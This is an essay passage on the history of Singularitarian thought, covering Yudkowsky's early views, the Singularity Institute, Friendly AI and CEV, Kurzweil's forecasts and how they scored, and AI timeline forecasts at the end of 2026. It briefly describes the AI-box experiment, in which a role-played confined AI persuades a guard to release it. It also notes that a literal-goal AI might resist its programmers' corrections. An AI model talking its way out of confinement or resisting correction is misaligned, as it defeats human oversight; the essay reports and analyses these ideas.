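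Nick Bostrom had found the gap in this reasoning by December 1998. He pointed out on the Extropians' list that some very intelligent people are also very wicked. He argued that a superintelligence might recognise what is good and still have no wish to do it, so its builders should give it strong moral drives, including a high value on human survival. Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer". He asked how Bostrom would define "human" and warned that, if the definition was too rigid, the machine might keep people alive for ever, forbid them to change and leave them screaming with boredom. He wanted to program the machine to look for correct answers and work out morality for itself.

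Bostrom and Yudkowsky each had half of what became the standard case for worrying about AI. Bostrom saw that intelligence does not guarantee good values, and Yudkowsky saw how badly people might go wrong in specifying values for an AI. Together, these ideas give good reason for fear, but in 1998 Yudkowsky believed only the second, and he took it as a reason not to specify values at all.

### Shock levels and the SL4 list

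In 1999 Yudkowsky published a scale of "future shock levels", which measured how strange a future a person could contemplate calmly. Level zero was everyday technology, and level one was the frontier of existing technology as *Wired* presented it. Level two covered futures familiar to science fiction fans, such as medical immortality. Level three included nanotechnology and human-level AI, and level four was the Singularity.

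The scale was partly a guide to persuasion, since people rarely accept an idea several levels above their own. *Yudkowsky's scale of future shock levels*, from the Foresight Institute, presented it as a tool of "memetic engineering", which means deliberately designing ideas to spread. Many readers instead took it as a ranking. Yudkowsky complained that they used the levels to describe what fascinated them, when he had meant to measure what no longer shocked them. For example, he placed New Agers at about minus three because pyramids could still impress them.

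In February 2000 he started a mailing list called SL4, for "Shock Level Four". The name indicated who the list was for. Members were supposed to take the possibility of superintelligence for granted and discuss what to do about it, while anyone who wanted to argue about whether it could happen could do so elsewhere. This saved a lot of repetition, but it also made calmness about superintelligence a mark of status. The scale has no place for someone who understands the Singularity and thinks the idea is wrong, so that person looks much like someone who is merely shocked by it.

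*Shock Levels are Point Estimates*, a later post on LessWrong, argued that the levels exist only because each futurist imagines a single future. If futurists considered many possible futures, the better-informed ones would think some technologies more likely and others less likely, rather than simply expecting more technology overall. The post made an exception for level four, which depends on one powerful technology.

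SL4 members also took an interest in Vinge's claim that a superintelligence could talk its way out of confinement. In the "AI-box experiment", Yudkowsky played a confined AI and tried, in a typed conversation, to persuade another person to let him out. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists two games in 2002 and one in 2005, all of which he won. One opponent, David McFadzean, had helped put Robin Hanson's betting market on the web. The players kept their conversations secret, and Yudkowsky later lost two other games. The results are therefore weak evidence about superintelligence, but they suggest that a human guard's determination is not much of a safeguard.

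### What the Principles asked for

Yudkowsky's "Singularitarian Principles" of January 2000 redefined the word "Singularitarian" using four principles. He listed five more that described what most Singularitarians believed or ought to do, and he allowed members to reject any of these five. The extended edition dates from April 2001, by which time some of his own beliefs were changing.

Yudkowsky began by claiming that superintelligence was desirable as well as possible. He argued that delay was pointless because somebody would eventually build either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and a superintelligence might at least have a conscience. The best outcome, which he called Apotheosis, was endless growth for every human being, though he presented this as a hope and not a promise. He thought even a superintelligence that exterminated humanity might be a goal worth sharing, since dying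 in the creation of something better seemed to him less pointless than dying of old age.

Yudkowsky held that a Singularitarian's main duty was to act, and he graded levels of effort. Helping when a chance came up counted as 25%, looking for chances as 50%, and making plans that created them as 80%. Singularitarians also had to treat one another's successes as their own, and to carry on alone if every other member died in an accident. If Alice gave Bob a million dollars for his plan, Bob owed her no gratitude, because she was pursuing her own goal through him.

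Another duty, nonsuppression, prohibited Singularitarians from trying to ban other people's technology. Yudkowsky applied this even to nanotechnology, which he believed would lead to a worldwide war. He thought a ban would push the work towards rogue states and terrorists, and that people who learned to fear nanotechnology would soon want to regulate AI too. He compared suppression to steering a car "by shooting out the tires". His institute, now called MIRI, holds almost the opposite view and wants all AI development to stop until someone has solved the alignment problem.

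Yudkowsky took particular care to keep mysticism out of Singularitarianism. He distinguished technology from magic by whether someone pressed a button or chanted a spell. He allowed people to believe privately that the Singularity would trigger Armageddon, as long as they kept the two terms separate, mentioned the belief at most once and did not let it affect the engineering. He expected publicity to attract "a lot of loonies" and wanted grounds to disown them.

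The rule separated Singularitarians from religious groups by their methods, since their hopes of ending death and suffering were as large as any religion's. Yudkowsky had trouble following it himself. In February 1999 he had argued that designers could leave initial goals out of an AI altogether, because it would reach its own conclusions about what to do. He had no evidence that those conclusions would be good. He had let his faith in intelligence affect the engineering, which he would not allow a believer in Armageddon to do.

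### An institute to build the machine

Yudkowsky published *The Plan to Singularity* (2000) on the same day as the Principles. It described how to reach the Singularity by 2010, or preferably 2005. Volunteers would write an open-source AI architecture. Companies would adopt it to find errors in software and make programming cheaper, and their profits would pay for better versions. The result would be the self-improving "seed AI" he had described in 1998. Finally, the Singularitarians would rent supercomputers and run what he called the Last Program.

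The plan needed rich sympathisers in Silicon Valley, no interference from politicians and no fashionable television programmes about the Singularity. It also needed a nonprofit organisation to receive donations. Yudkowsky expected to start with one or two full-time developers and grow to a couple of dozen staff, with most of the money eventually coming from a few millionaires.

Yudkowsky was right that AI would become valuable as a tool for programmers, but less accurate about how people would build it. He thought a seed AI would take a tremendous amount of brilliant original design, and rejected the idea that a few simple principles and a lot of hardware would be enough. The systems that now write software contain many clever ideas, but they owe much of their ability to general learning methods applied on an enormous scale.

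Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, and Sabine Stoeckel, who later took his surname, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Yudkowsky in July 2000 and provided the money. Atkins had met Yudkowsky on the Extropians' list. In a message that Yudkowsky answered in June 1999, Atkins called himself an "old fogey" at 25 and said it might be nice to get into space before the superintelligences arrived. According to the encyclopedia article *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute's original purpose was to accelerate AI. On its tax returns, it stated its aim as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence".

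Yudkowsky soon marked large parts of the plan obsolete. He now thought a small private team might build the seed AI in three stages, without first creating an industry. The Institute gained tax-exempt status in 2001, and Yudkowsky invited donations by cheque, credit card or PayPal in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*. That July the Institute launched Flare, a programming language for seed AI. The encyclopedia article *Singularity Institute* (2011) describes Flare as having features inspired by Python, Java, Lisp and several other languages. The Institute cancelled Flare in 2003 and never built a seed AI.

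### How he changed his mind

Yudkowsky traced his original assumption that a superintelligence would be ethical to an argument with his parents. In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, he recalled that they answered his doubts about Judaism by saying that experience mattered more than intelligence. He decided that people who played down intelligence did not understand it. When someone later told him that intelligence has nothing to do with being a good person, he thought they were making the same mistake. His own ethics had come from hard thinking, so he supposed that a superintelligence would think harder and be more ethical.

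The emails show this belief weakening before he gave it up. One of his regular opponents, who signed himself den Otter, hoped to copy his mind into a computer and become a superintelligence. In September 1999 Yudkowsky replied that if any of den Otter's motives survived that change, a designer could use the same method to build a reliably benevolent mind.

Yudkowsky (2000) developed the argument the following March in *Otter vs. Yudkowsky*. All sufficiently advanced minds may end up with the same goals, in which case nothing people do beforehand will matter. If they do not, a designer can give a mind starting instructions, which it will follow "for lack of anything better to do". It makes sense to include the instructions because they would do little harm in the first case and might save everyone in the second. He imagined a "Sysop Mind", named after the system operator who runs a computer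 network, that would let people do as they liked but stop them from harming one another. This was quite similar to Bostrom's 1998 proposal.

Yudkowsky later remembered the change rather differently. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he traced it to a thought he had in 2000 about his donor Brian Atkins, who would probably prefer not to die even if life had no meaning. Yudkowsky had written that donors were owed no gratitude, but he did think Atkins should know what he was paying for. He also reasoned that if people cared about surviving whether or not life had a meaning, they had a reason to support a rival project that respected their wish. So he began to work out a "fallback morality" to write into the AI, expecting it to be a small repair.

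The emails cast some doubt on this account, because the "Sysop Mind" already had a fallback morality four months before the Institute existed. Atkins may well have influenced him, but the essay probably makes the change seem tidier than it was. Yudkowsky admitted in 2008 that he did not trust his memory of these arguments and found it too painful to reread his old writing.

Yudkowsky thought his reasons for starting the work mattered less than the work itself. He could no longer rely on an AI to discover what was right, so he had to explain how to program a morality into it. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), he set out to describe the design of a benevolent AI and how its psychology would differ from a human's. One of the main ideas was that an AI should treat its programmers' statements about its goals as evidence of what they meant, not as the final definition. Suppose the programmers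 tell it to give people whatever they ask for, and later add that it should not give them poison. An AI that took the first statement as its goal might resist the correction, but one that treated both statements as evidence would use the correction to learn more about its real goal.

This partly answered his 1998 objection, since the designers could make mistakes and correct them. But something still had to determine what the statements were evidence about, and an AI that misread its programmers' intentions could misread their corrections too. He also had not entirely given up the old assumption that superintelligent meant super-ethical. In the April 2001 edition of the Principles he wrote that he had once been sure of it, and added "(probably true)".

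LessWrong Wiki's *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* puts the last stage of the change in 2003. According to *[SEQ RERUN] My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky recognised his mistakes when he thought of intelligence as an optimisation process, meaning anything that steers the world towards some outcomes and away from others. Natural selection is one such process, and it has produced both eyes and parasites without any regard for welfare. Making an optimisation process more powerful makes it better at reaching its target but does not change the target, so on this view a superintelligence with the wrong goal would keep pursuing it.

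Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, wrote that he had to stop and admit, "I don't know how to do this yet." He had understood that you could do everything you were supposed to do and "Nature was still allowed to kill you". He judged his early work most harshly in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, where he wrote, "You don't build a superintelligence based on an interim understanding." He also advised visitors to his website to assume that anything from 2001 or earlier was written by a different person with the same name.

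### Coherent extrapolated volition

If an AI would not find the right goal by itself, somebody had to choose one. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that the AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. He joked that the paper would stay current until late June, when he planned to have an unexpected insight, then added that the insight had come after two days. He now thought "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" was a more accurate name for the AI.

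Yudkowsky illustrated "volition" with two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Someone who wants the diamond and wrongly thinks it is in box A will ask for box A, but their volition is to get box B. "Extrapolated" means the AI works out what people would choose if they had the relevant knowledge and had thought about it properly. "Coherent" means it acts where those choices agree, and holds back where they conflict or where it cannot predict them with confidence.

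One advantage was that the programmers would not have to settle moral questions for everyone else. Another was that people would have less reason to fight over who built the first superintelligence, since every careful project would be trying to carry out the same wishes. Yudkowsky later connected the worry about such a fight with Atkins.

The proposal works best when people disagree about facts. If two people want a disease cured but disagree about which drug works, more knowledge will bring them together. More knowledge may not help if one of them values tradition more than freedom and the other does not. The result could also depend on the order in which a person learns things, so the same person could have several possible better-informed selves who want different things. Someone would also have to tell the AI whose wishes count, which brings back the question Yudkowsky had put to Bostrom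 about how to define "human". Yudkowsky offered a way of thinking about the goal, but nobody knew how to write it as a program.

### The people who kept building

Others in the same circles thought they would learn how to make AI safe by building it. Ben Goertzel ran a New York company called Webmind, which tried to create a thinking machine on the internet and collapsed in 2001. He continued with a smaller company, Novamente. Peter Voss, an entrepreneur and admirer of Ayn Rand, started Adaptive AI in 2001 with a similar ambition.

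Shane Legg, a young New Zealander, worked for both Goertzel and Voss. When Goertzel needed a title for a book about machines with broad abilities, Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence", and the phrase caught on. Legg then left for Switzerland to do a doctorate on how to define and measure machine intelligence.

The two camps never separated completely. Goertzel became the Institute's director of research in 2007, and the Institute helped pay for OpenCog, his open-source AI project. He stepped down in 2010, the same year he published a criticism of the Institute's central argument.

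In 2008 Legg explained his disagreement in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay about his own folly. He thought that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss something important. He also thought that solving it would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a group that insisted on solving it first would probably lose the race and have little effect on the future. Yudkowsky answered that safety could not be added later, because "'Do the right thing' is not a module, it is the AI." He said that the builders he knew did not understand even the basic problems he had already worked out, and that people who kept watching their rivals would never see what the problem required.

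Legg was thinking mainly about the chance of finishing first, and Yudkowsky about the chance of a good result. Neither could measure the number he relied on, but invented numbers can illustrate their disagreement. Suppose a careful group has a 1% chance of finishing first and an 80% chance of a good result if it does. Its chance of both is 0.8%. Suppose a faster group has a 20% chance of finishing first. If its machine then has a 5% chance of turning out well, its chance of both is 1%, and speed looks slightly better. If the 5% is instead 2%, its chance of both falls to 0.4%, and caution looks better.

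Legg's forecast about the race has held up well so far. He co-founded DeepMind in 2010, and companies like it, with far more money and computing power than the Institute ever had, built the most capable AI systems.

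## Kurzweil, the popular Singularity and the record of its forecasts

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the Singularity to a far larger public than Yudkowsky or the Extropians did. He was known for a reading machine for the blind, music synthesizers and speech-recognition software. His books *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) sold widely, and in 2011 *Time* announced on its cover that man would become immortal in 2045. He also helped start the Singularity Institute's conferences, the Singularity Summits.

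Kurzweil has been unusually willing to name dates. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he expects that by 2029 AI will match people at everything they do. He thinks that by 2045 people will have merged with their machines and become a billion times more intelligent. He has kept to 2029 since the 1990s, so his main forecast is easier to check than most.

### An extrapolation from computer prices

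Kurzweil argued in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) that progress keeps speeding up because people use each generation of tools to make the next. In his simplest model, the computing power a dollar buys is proportional to what engineers know, and engineers learn at a rate proportional to that power. This gives ordinary exponential growth, the *p* = 1 case of the toy equation for the 1998 debate. He added that the world's spending on computers also grows exponentially, which makes the doubling time itself shrink. The formula he derived contains a mistake, because its exponent grows only with the square of time, but the curve he fitted to the data has the shape he described.

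The data came from 49 calculators and computers built during the twentieth century. Calculations per second per $1,000 doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the end of the century. Kurzweil accepted that any one technology eventually levels off. He expected flat silicon chips to level off by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to replace them, as transistors had replaced vacuum tubes.

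His fitted curve says that in year *y*, $1,000 buys 10^*x* calculations per second, where

*x* = 6 × 3.4^((*y* − 1900)/100) − 11

His case for human-level AI can be set out in five steps, each with its own assumption:

1. The brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, because it has 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and each connection performs 200 calculations per second. *Assumption:* a signal at a connection is worth one simple calculation, and nothing else in the cell matters much.
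2. In 2000, *x* is 9.4, so $1,000 buys about 2.5 × 10⁹ calculations per second. *Assumption:* one scale can compare a mechanical calculator, a personal computer and a brain.
3. The brain is therefore about 8 million times faster, a gap of 23 doublings. *Assumption:* a machine that matches the brain's speed can also do its work.
4. The curve closes that gap in late 2023. *Assumption:* the trend continues, and even speeds up, through technologies that nobody has yet put on sale.
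5. AI reaches human level by 2029. *Assumption:* researchers find the right software within a few years of getting the hardware.

Kurzweil pointed out that the first assumption matters less than it seems. If the brain is a hundred times more powerful than assumed, the date is only about six years later. The fourth assumption matters much more, because if computing power per dollar doubles every two years instead of every year, the 23 doublings take until 2046.

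Kurzweil reached the date of 2045 by a similar calculation in *The Singularity Is Near*. He estimated that $1,000 would by then buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, his figure for all human brains together. If the world spent a trillion dollars on computers that year, it would add a billion times that capacity. He called this the Singularity because he thought an addition that large would transform human life. Mathematically, though, a billion is no more special a threshold than a million. Kurzweil himself wrote that growth would stay finite and only look like a break to people living through it.

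Home computer hardware has fallen short of Kurzweil's forecast. In 2023 a leading graphics card, Nvidia's RTX 4090, cost about $1,600, close to $1,000 in 2001 dollars. It could perform roughly 8 × 10¹³ calculations per second in the standard number format, and 6.6 × 10¹⁴ in a less precise one that neural networks can use. Kurzweil's figure was 30 to 240 times higher, or five to eight doublings. His forecast for supercomputers was closer. He expected them to match the brain by 2010, and two American machines reached his figure, at peak speed, in 2012.

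Kurzweil thought the most compelling route to the software was to copy the brain. Researchers would slice and scan frozen brains, and by 2030 they would send billions of blood-cell-sized robots through the capillaries of living ones. Nobody is close to doing that. He also suggested training very large neural networks to understand written documents. He expected computers to read on their own by the second decade of the century, and then to work through all the world's literature. This describes fairly well how companies later built language models.

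The essay opened by promising $40 trillion to anyone who read and understood it. When it reached the Extropians' mailing list in February 2001, a member who signed as Hal wrote that he had no extra $40 trillion in his pockets, but thought it was a pretty good essay anyway.

### Joy, Lanier, Hofstadter and Horgan

One of the best-known replies to Kurzweil came from Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, who met him at a conference in 1998 and came away fearing that he might be right. In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which *Wired* published in April 2000, Joy compared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics with nuclear weapons. He argued that the new technologies would require mainly knowledge, rather than the rare materials and large industrial effort needed for a bomb, and that their products might copy themselves, so a small group or a single accident could do enormous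 damage. He proposed "relinquishment", an agreement not to pursue the most dangerous kinds of research.

Kurzweil rejected this remedy, arguing that a broad ban would require something like a totalitarian state and would drive the work underground. But he defended Joy's view that the dangers were real. When a Nobel laureate on a panel said that self-replicating nanomachines were a hundred years away, Kurzweil agreed that they might take a hundred years at the current rate of progress. But he said the rate was doubling every decade, so that much progress would take only 25 years.

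Kurzweil's figure of 25 years results from crediting each decade with the speed it reaches only at its end, while a smooth doubling gives about 30. More importantly, the 25 years have passed and nobody has built such a machine, so the laureate's estimate of a century, though it may have been wrong, was closer than Kurzweil's.

Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, disputed the idea that faster hardware would lead to machine intelligence. In "One Half a Manifesto" (2000) he accepted that chips were improving exponentially but said that software was not. He argued that large programs remained brittle and that programmers used up each gain in speed by making them more bloated. He also thought people who believed in machine intelligence would lower their own standards to make computers look clever. Kurzweil replied by citing speech-recognition software, which cost $5,000 in 1985 with a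 vocabulary of 1,000 words and $50 in 2000 with a vocabulary of 100,000.

Lanier described the software of his time accurately, and his objection resembles the "Murphy's Counterpoint" that Vinge had taken seriously. But his objection has held up poorly, as has Chislenko's remark about very fast insects, because neural networks do improve with more computing power and data. Kurzweil's own example, speech recognition, was an early case, because the recognizers learned from recordings.

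Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, organised a public symposium at Stanford in April 2000 on whether "spiritual robots" would replace humanity by 2100. Kurzweil, Joy and Moravec spoke. Hofstadter found their ideas hard to assess because they mixed sense and nonsense so thoroughly, and in 2007 he compared them to good food blended with dog excrement. He still took the subject seriously and complained that other scientists would not. In 2023 he said that language models had shaken his beliefs about the mind and that he now feared machines would soon far surpass people.

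In a 2008 essay for *IEEE Spectrum*, the science writer John Horgan called the Singularity a religious vision rather than a scientific one. He also argued that nobody could copy a mind into a machine, because neuroscientists had no idea how the brain's signals encode thoughts. Kurzweil had already answered the charge of religion in 2005. He admitted some likeness to religious hopes but said he had not been looking for a substitute faith. He had started studying trends so that he could design inventions to suit the technology on sale when he finished them.

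Kurzweil had a personal stake. He was taking about 250 pills a day in the hope of surviving until medicine could keep him alive indefinitely. But hoping for an outcome does not show that he was wrong to forecast it. Horgan's second point was stronger and is still largely true of the brain. AI advanced anyway, because the most capable systems did not need a copy of the brain.

### Singularity University

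In 2009 Kurzweil and Peter Diamandis, the entrepreneur behind the X Prize for private spaceflight, opened Singularity University at a NASA research centre in California. Google was among its first and largest backers. The school gave no degrees. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, it charged $15,000 for nine days of executive training and $25,000 for a ten-week graduate course. Students heard about fast-moving technologies and planned companies that might help a billion people within ten years.

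Singularity University became a for-profit company a few years later, and executive training and conferences grew more important. In 2018 Bloomberg reported that a student had accused a teacher of sexual assault, that an executive had stolen money, and that Google had ended its yearly grant of $1.5 million. The company gave up its NASA campus, shortened its name to Singularity, and kept selling courses and events.

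The school did more to spread Kurzweil's way of thinking among managers than to advance research on superintelligence. It also had a business reason to protect his reputation as a forecaster, since its customers paid to learn how to use exponential trends.

### How the old forecasts did

The table has separate ratings for each forecast's date and mechanism because a forecast can be right about one and wrong about the other.

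| Forecast | Date, as of December 2026 | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| **Good (1965):** an ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not before 2000 | Wrong | AI now helps to design AI, as he expected, but no explosion has followed yet |
| **Vinge (1993):** superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and surprising before 2005 or after 2030 | The thirty years ran out in 2023; the wider range is still open | Largely right that better hardware would drive progress |
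| **Yudkowsky (1996–2000):** a Singularity in 2021, or by 2010 with his plan; self-improving AI by about 2020 | Wrong | Wrong so far, since large companies and general learning methods did what he expected of a small team's ingenious design |
| **Extropian poll (2002):** the next great upheaval in 2017, on average | Too vague to score | None given |
| **Kurzweil (2001):** $1,000 buys a brain's computing power in 2023 | Wrong by five to eight doublings | Partly right, since the trend continued but more slowly |
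| **Kurzweil (2001):** self-replicating nanomachines in about 25 years | Wrong | No sign of it |
| **Kurzweil (1999):** human-level AI by 2029 | Open, and now fairly plausible | Right about neural networks and reading, wrong about brain scans |
| **Kurzweil (2005):** the Singularity in 2045 | Open | Open |

Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 looks much better than the hardware forecast it was based on, partly because AI developers filled buildings with expensive chips and spread the cost over millions of users instead of waiting for a $1,000 computer to be powerful enough. Kurzweil deserves some credit for including growing expenditure in his model, but he used it to explain why the fall in computing prices would speed up, which did not happen.

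In 2002, Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that by the end of 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation. That deadline has not arrived. Language models have already passed short versions of the test, but the bet requires two-hour interviews.

### Marking Kurzweil's homework

Kurzweil also made many smaller predictions, and he gave himself very high marks for them. In 2010 The Kurzweil Library's *How My Predictions Are Faring* reviewed 147 predictions for 2009 from *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. According to IEEE Spectrum, an earlier review covered 108 predictions, and he judged 89 of them "entirely correct" and another 13 essentially correct.

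Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought other people should judge Kurzweil's predictions. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013), he divided the same book's forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. Nine people took part, and one rated all 172. A second group rated statements separately through Youtopia, a website that awarded points for good deeds. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019, and 34 volunteers made 3,078 ratings.

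| Who marked | Predictions | True or nearly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, for 2009 (first count) | 108 | 94% | – |
| Kurzweil, for 2009 (second count) | 147 | 86% | – |
| Armstrong's volunteers, for 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers, for 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's volunteers, for 2019 | 105 | about 24% | about 65% |

The volunteers' percentages are shares of ratings rather than of predictions, and most of the remaining ratings were "cannot decide". Even so, the gap between Kurzweil's marks and everyone else's is too large to be explained by method. His second set of forecasts also did much worse than his first, as one would expect if he was roughly right about the direction of change but wrong about its speed.

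Armstrong published the results for each prediction as *Kurzweil's predictions' individual scores*. The volunteers unanimously rejected five of the statements about 2019, all of them about virtual reality or communication. Kurzweil had expected routine phone calls with three-dimensional images and a fully convincing artificial sense of touch. The volunteers gave their highest rating for accuracy to the statement that society would still have an underclass. A less obvious prediction, that people would use nearly unbreakable encryption while databases recorded almost everything they did, scored almost as well.

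Counting predictions is a crude way to measure foresight. One volunteer graded a forecast that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, and another that local roads would still be conventional. The first was false, and the second was true but took no skill to make. Predictions are also linked, so someone who is wrong about the price of computers may be wrong about twenty products that depend on it. Armstrong thought even a 30% success rate was far better than chance for such specific claims. When a reader asked how he had worked out the chance rate, he admitted it was a subjective impression.

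Some of the forecasts came true late, and not always because of technology. Kurzweil predicted that most teaching and most meetings would be remote by 2019. Neither prediction had come true by then, but both did in 2020, when a pandemic closed schools and offices.

### Are all AI forecasts alike?

Other forecasters had poor records too. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, taken from a database that researchers at the Singularity Institute had compiled. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, using the midpoint where the forecaster gave a range.

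The predicted dates varied widely, often by fifty years or more. Many fell 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made, including 21 of the 62 by supposed experts and 13 of the 33 by everybody else. That range is convenient for forecasters because it is soon enough to attract interest but far enough away to avoid embarrassment. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern.

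Armstrong and Sotala also tested a version of Horgan's charge, the "Maes-Garreau law", which holds that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, soon enough to be saved by it. The law failed the test, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. This suggests that fear of death does not explain most of the dates, though particular forecasters may still have been guilty of wishful thinking.

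Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted result, that experts did no better than anyone else or at least gave indistinguishable answers, came from a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016) explained in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the database had no column for expertise. The column they used recorded whether a prediction *relied on* expert authority, meaning somebody's unexplained judgement. Good, Moravec and Kurzweil therefore each appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that the finding was mistaken.

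Armstrong then regrouped the data:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ a great deal after all, though each is small. People who work on AGI may expect it soon because they know more, or they may have chosen the work because they already expected it soon. The table can't distinguish between these explanations. After the correction, every group but the last still tended to say "about twenty years."

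### Forecasts at the end of 2026

Forecasters now have a better measure to extrapolate than computer prices. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a task takes skilled humans when the model succeeds at it half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

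This measures ability directly, whereas Kurzweil inferred intelligence from hardware. But it covers a narrow range of work. In the same study, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at marking philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model by trial and error when a computer can check the answer, but this is harder when success depends on judgement.

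Statisticians have found the trend more reliable than the individual numbers. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do each task. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a plausible systematic error could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A rise from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

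The technology writer Ramez Naam doubts that the curve describes real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), he compared it with figures from inside OpenAI and Google for the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. The horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. At a doubling every 3.6 months, a 33-fold increase takes about a year and a half. A constant gap would only delay the forecasts by that much, but Naam found that the gap was growing.

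The biggest change of mind followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as before. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the comparison was with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and anything from 1.3 to 3 times was plausible. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate.

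The AI Futures Project published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on measurable predictions had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. After METR's assessment came out, the Project calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) that AI was now speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. In its most aggressive forecast, made less than three months earlier, the Project had put the chance of this at under 4%.

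Lifland and colleagues responded with several new extrapolations, whose median dates for AI that could replace the best human AI researchers ranged from February 2027 to mid-2028. The methods share much of their evidence, including self-reports from AI companies and METR's estimate, so their agreement is weaker support than it would be if they were independent. If the true speed-up is 1.3, many of the extrapolations would give later dates. Lifland and colleagues called their analysis of why the old model failed highly preliminary. They also want an urgent pause in AI development.

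Other forecasters give a wide range of dates, partly because they are forecasting different things. Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026) reports Shane Legg's estimate. By minimal AGI, he means a system that can do the mental tasks people typically can. The researcher Ege Erdil gave his estimate in a November debate hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The Forecasting Research Institute polled its panel in April and May for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Superforecasters are people with unusually good records at predicting world events.

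| Forecaster | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Legg | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 |
| Erdil | AI better than any human expert, through an intelligence explosion | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
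| Institute's superforecasters | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2047, if this century |
| Institute's experts | The same | Median of 2050, if this century |

Legg has said that he came to expect AGI by about 2028 after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* around 2001, so his date is not independent of Kurzweil's. Legg later co-founded a company that did a great deal to make his forecast come true.

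People who expected rapid progress have the better recent record. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters had expected much slower progress than occurred, AI experts somewhat slower, and company leaders slightly faster. When a leader said something would happen in six months, it usually happened in six to eighteen. This is a good reason to give the panel's late dates less weight, but not to ignore them. Eighteen months of good benchmark forecasts are weaker evidence about whether AI will master every office job, because that is a much broader event than the ones Todd could score.

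Forecasts of the date also leave open what happens next. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson wrote that METR's findings had shifted him strongly towards expecting AI to automate its own research soon, but only moderately towards expecting an intelligence explosion. More capable models were supplying much more research labour than he had expected, and a doubling of speed without a shortage of computing power ruled out the most pessimistic economists' models. A shortage could still appear later, so a company might automate all its researchers in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues expect, without setting off an explosion.

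## Rationalist norms and criticism from inside, 2006 to 2013

While Kurzweil was popularizing the Singularity, Eliezer Yudkowsky largely stopped designing a superintelligence and began teaching people how to reason. Robin Hanson started a group blog, Overcoming Bias, in November 2006 with support from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Yudkowsky became its other main author. He posted almost every day for long stretches. In 2009 he moved to a new site, LessWrong, where anyone could write and readers voted posts and comments up or down. His essays from those years are known as the Sequences.

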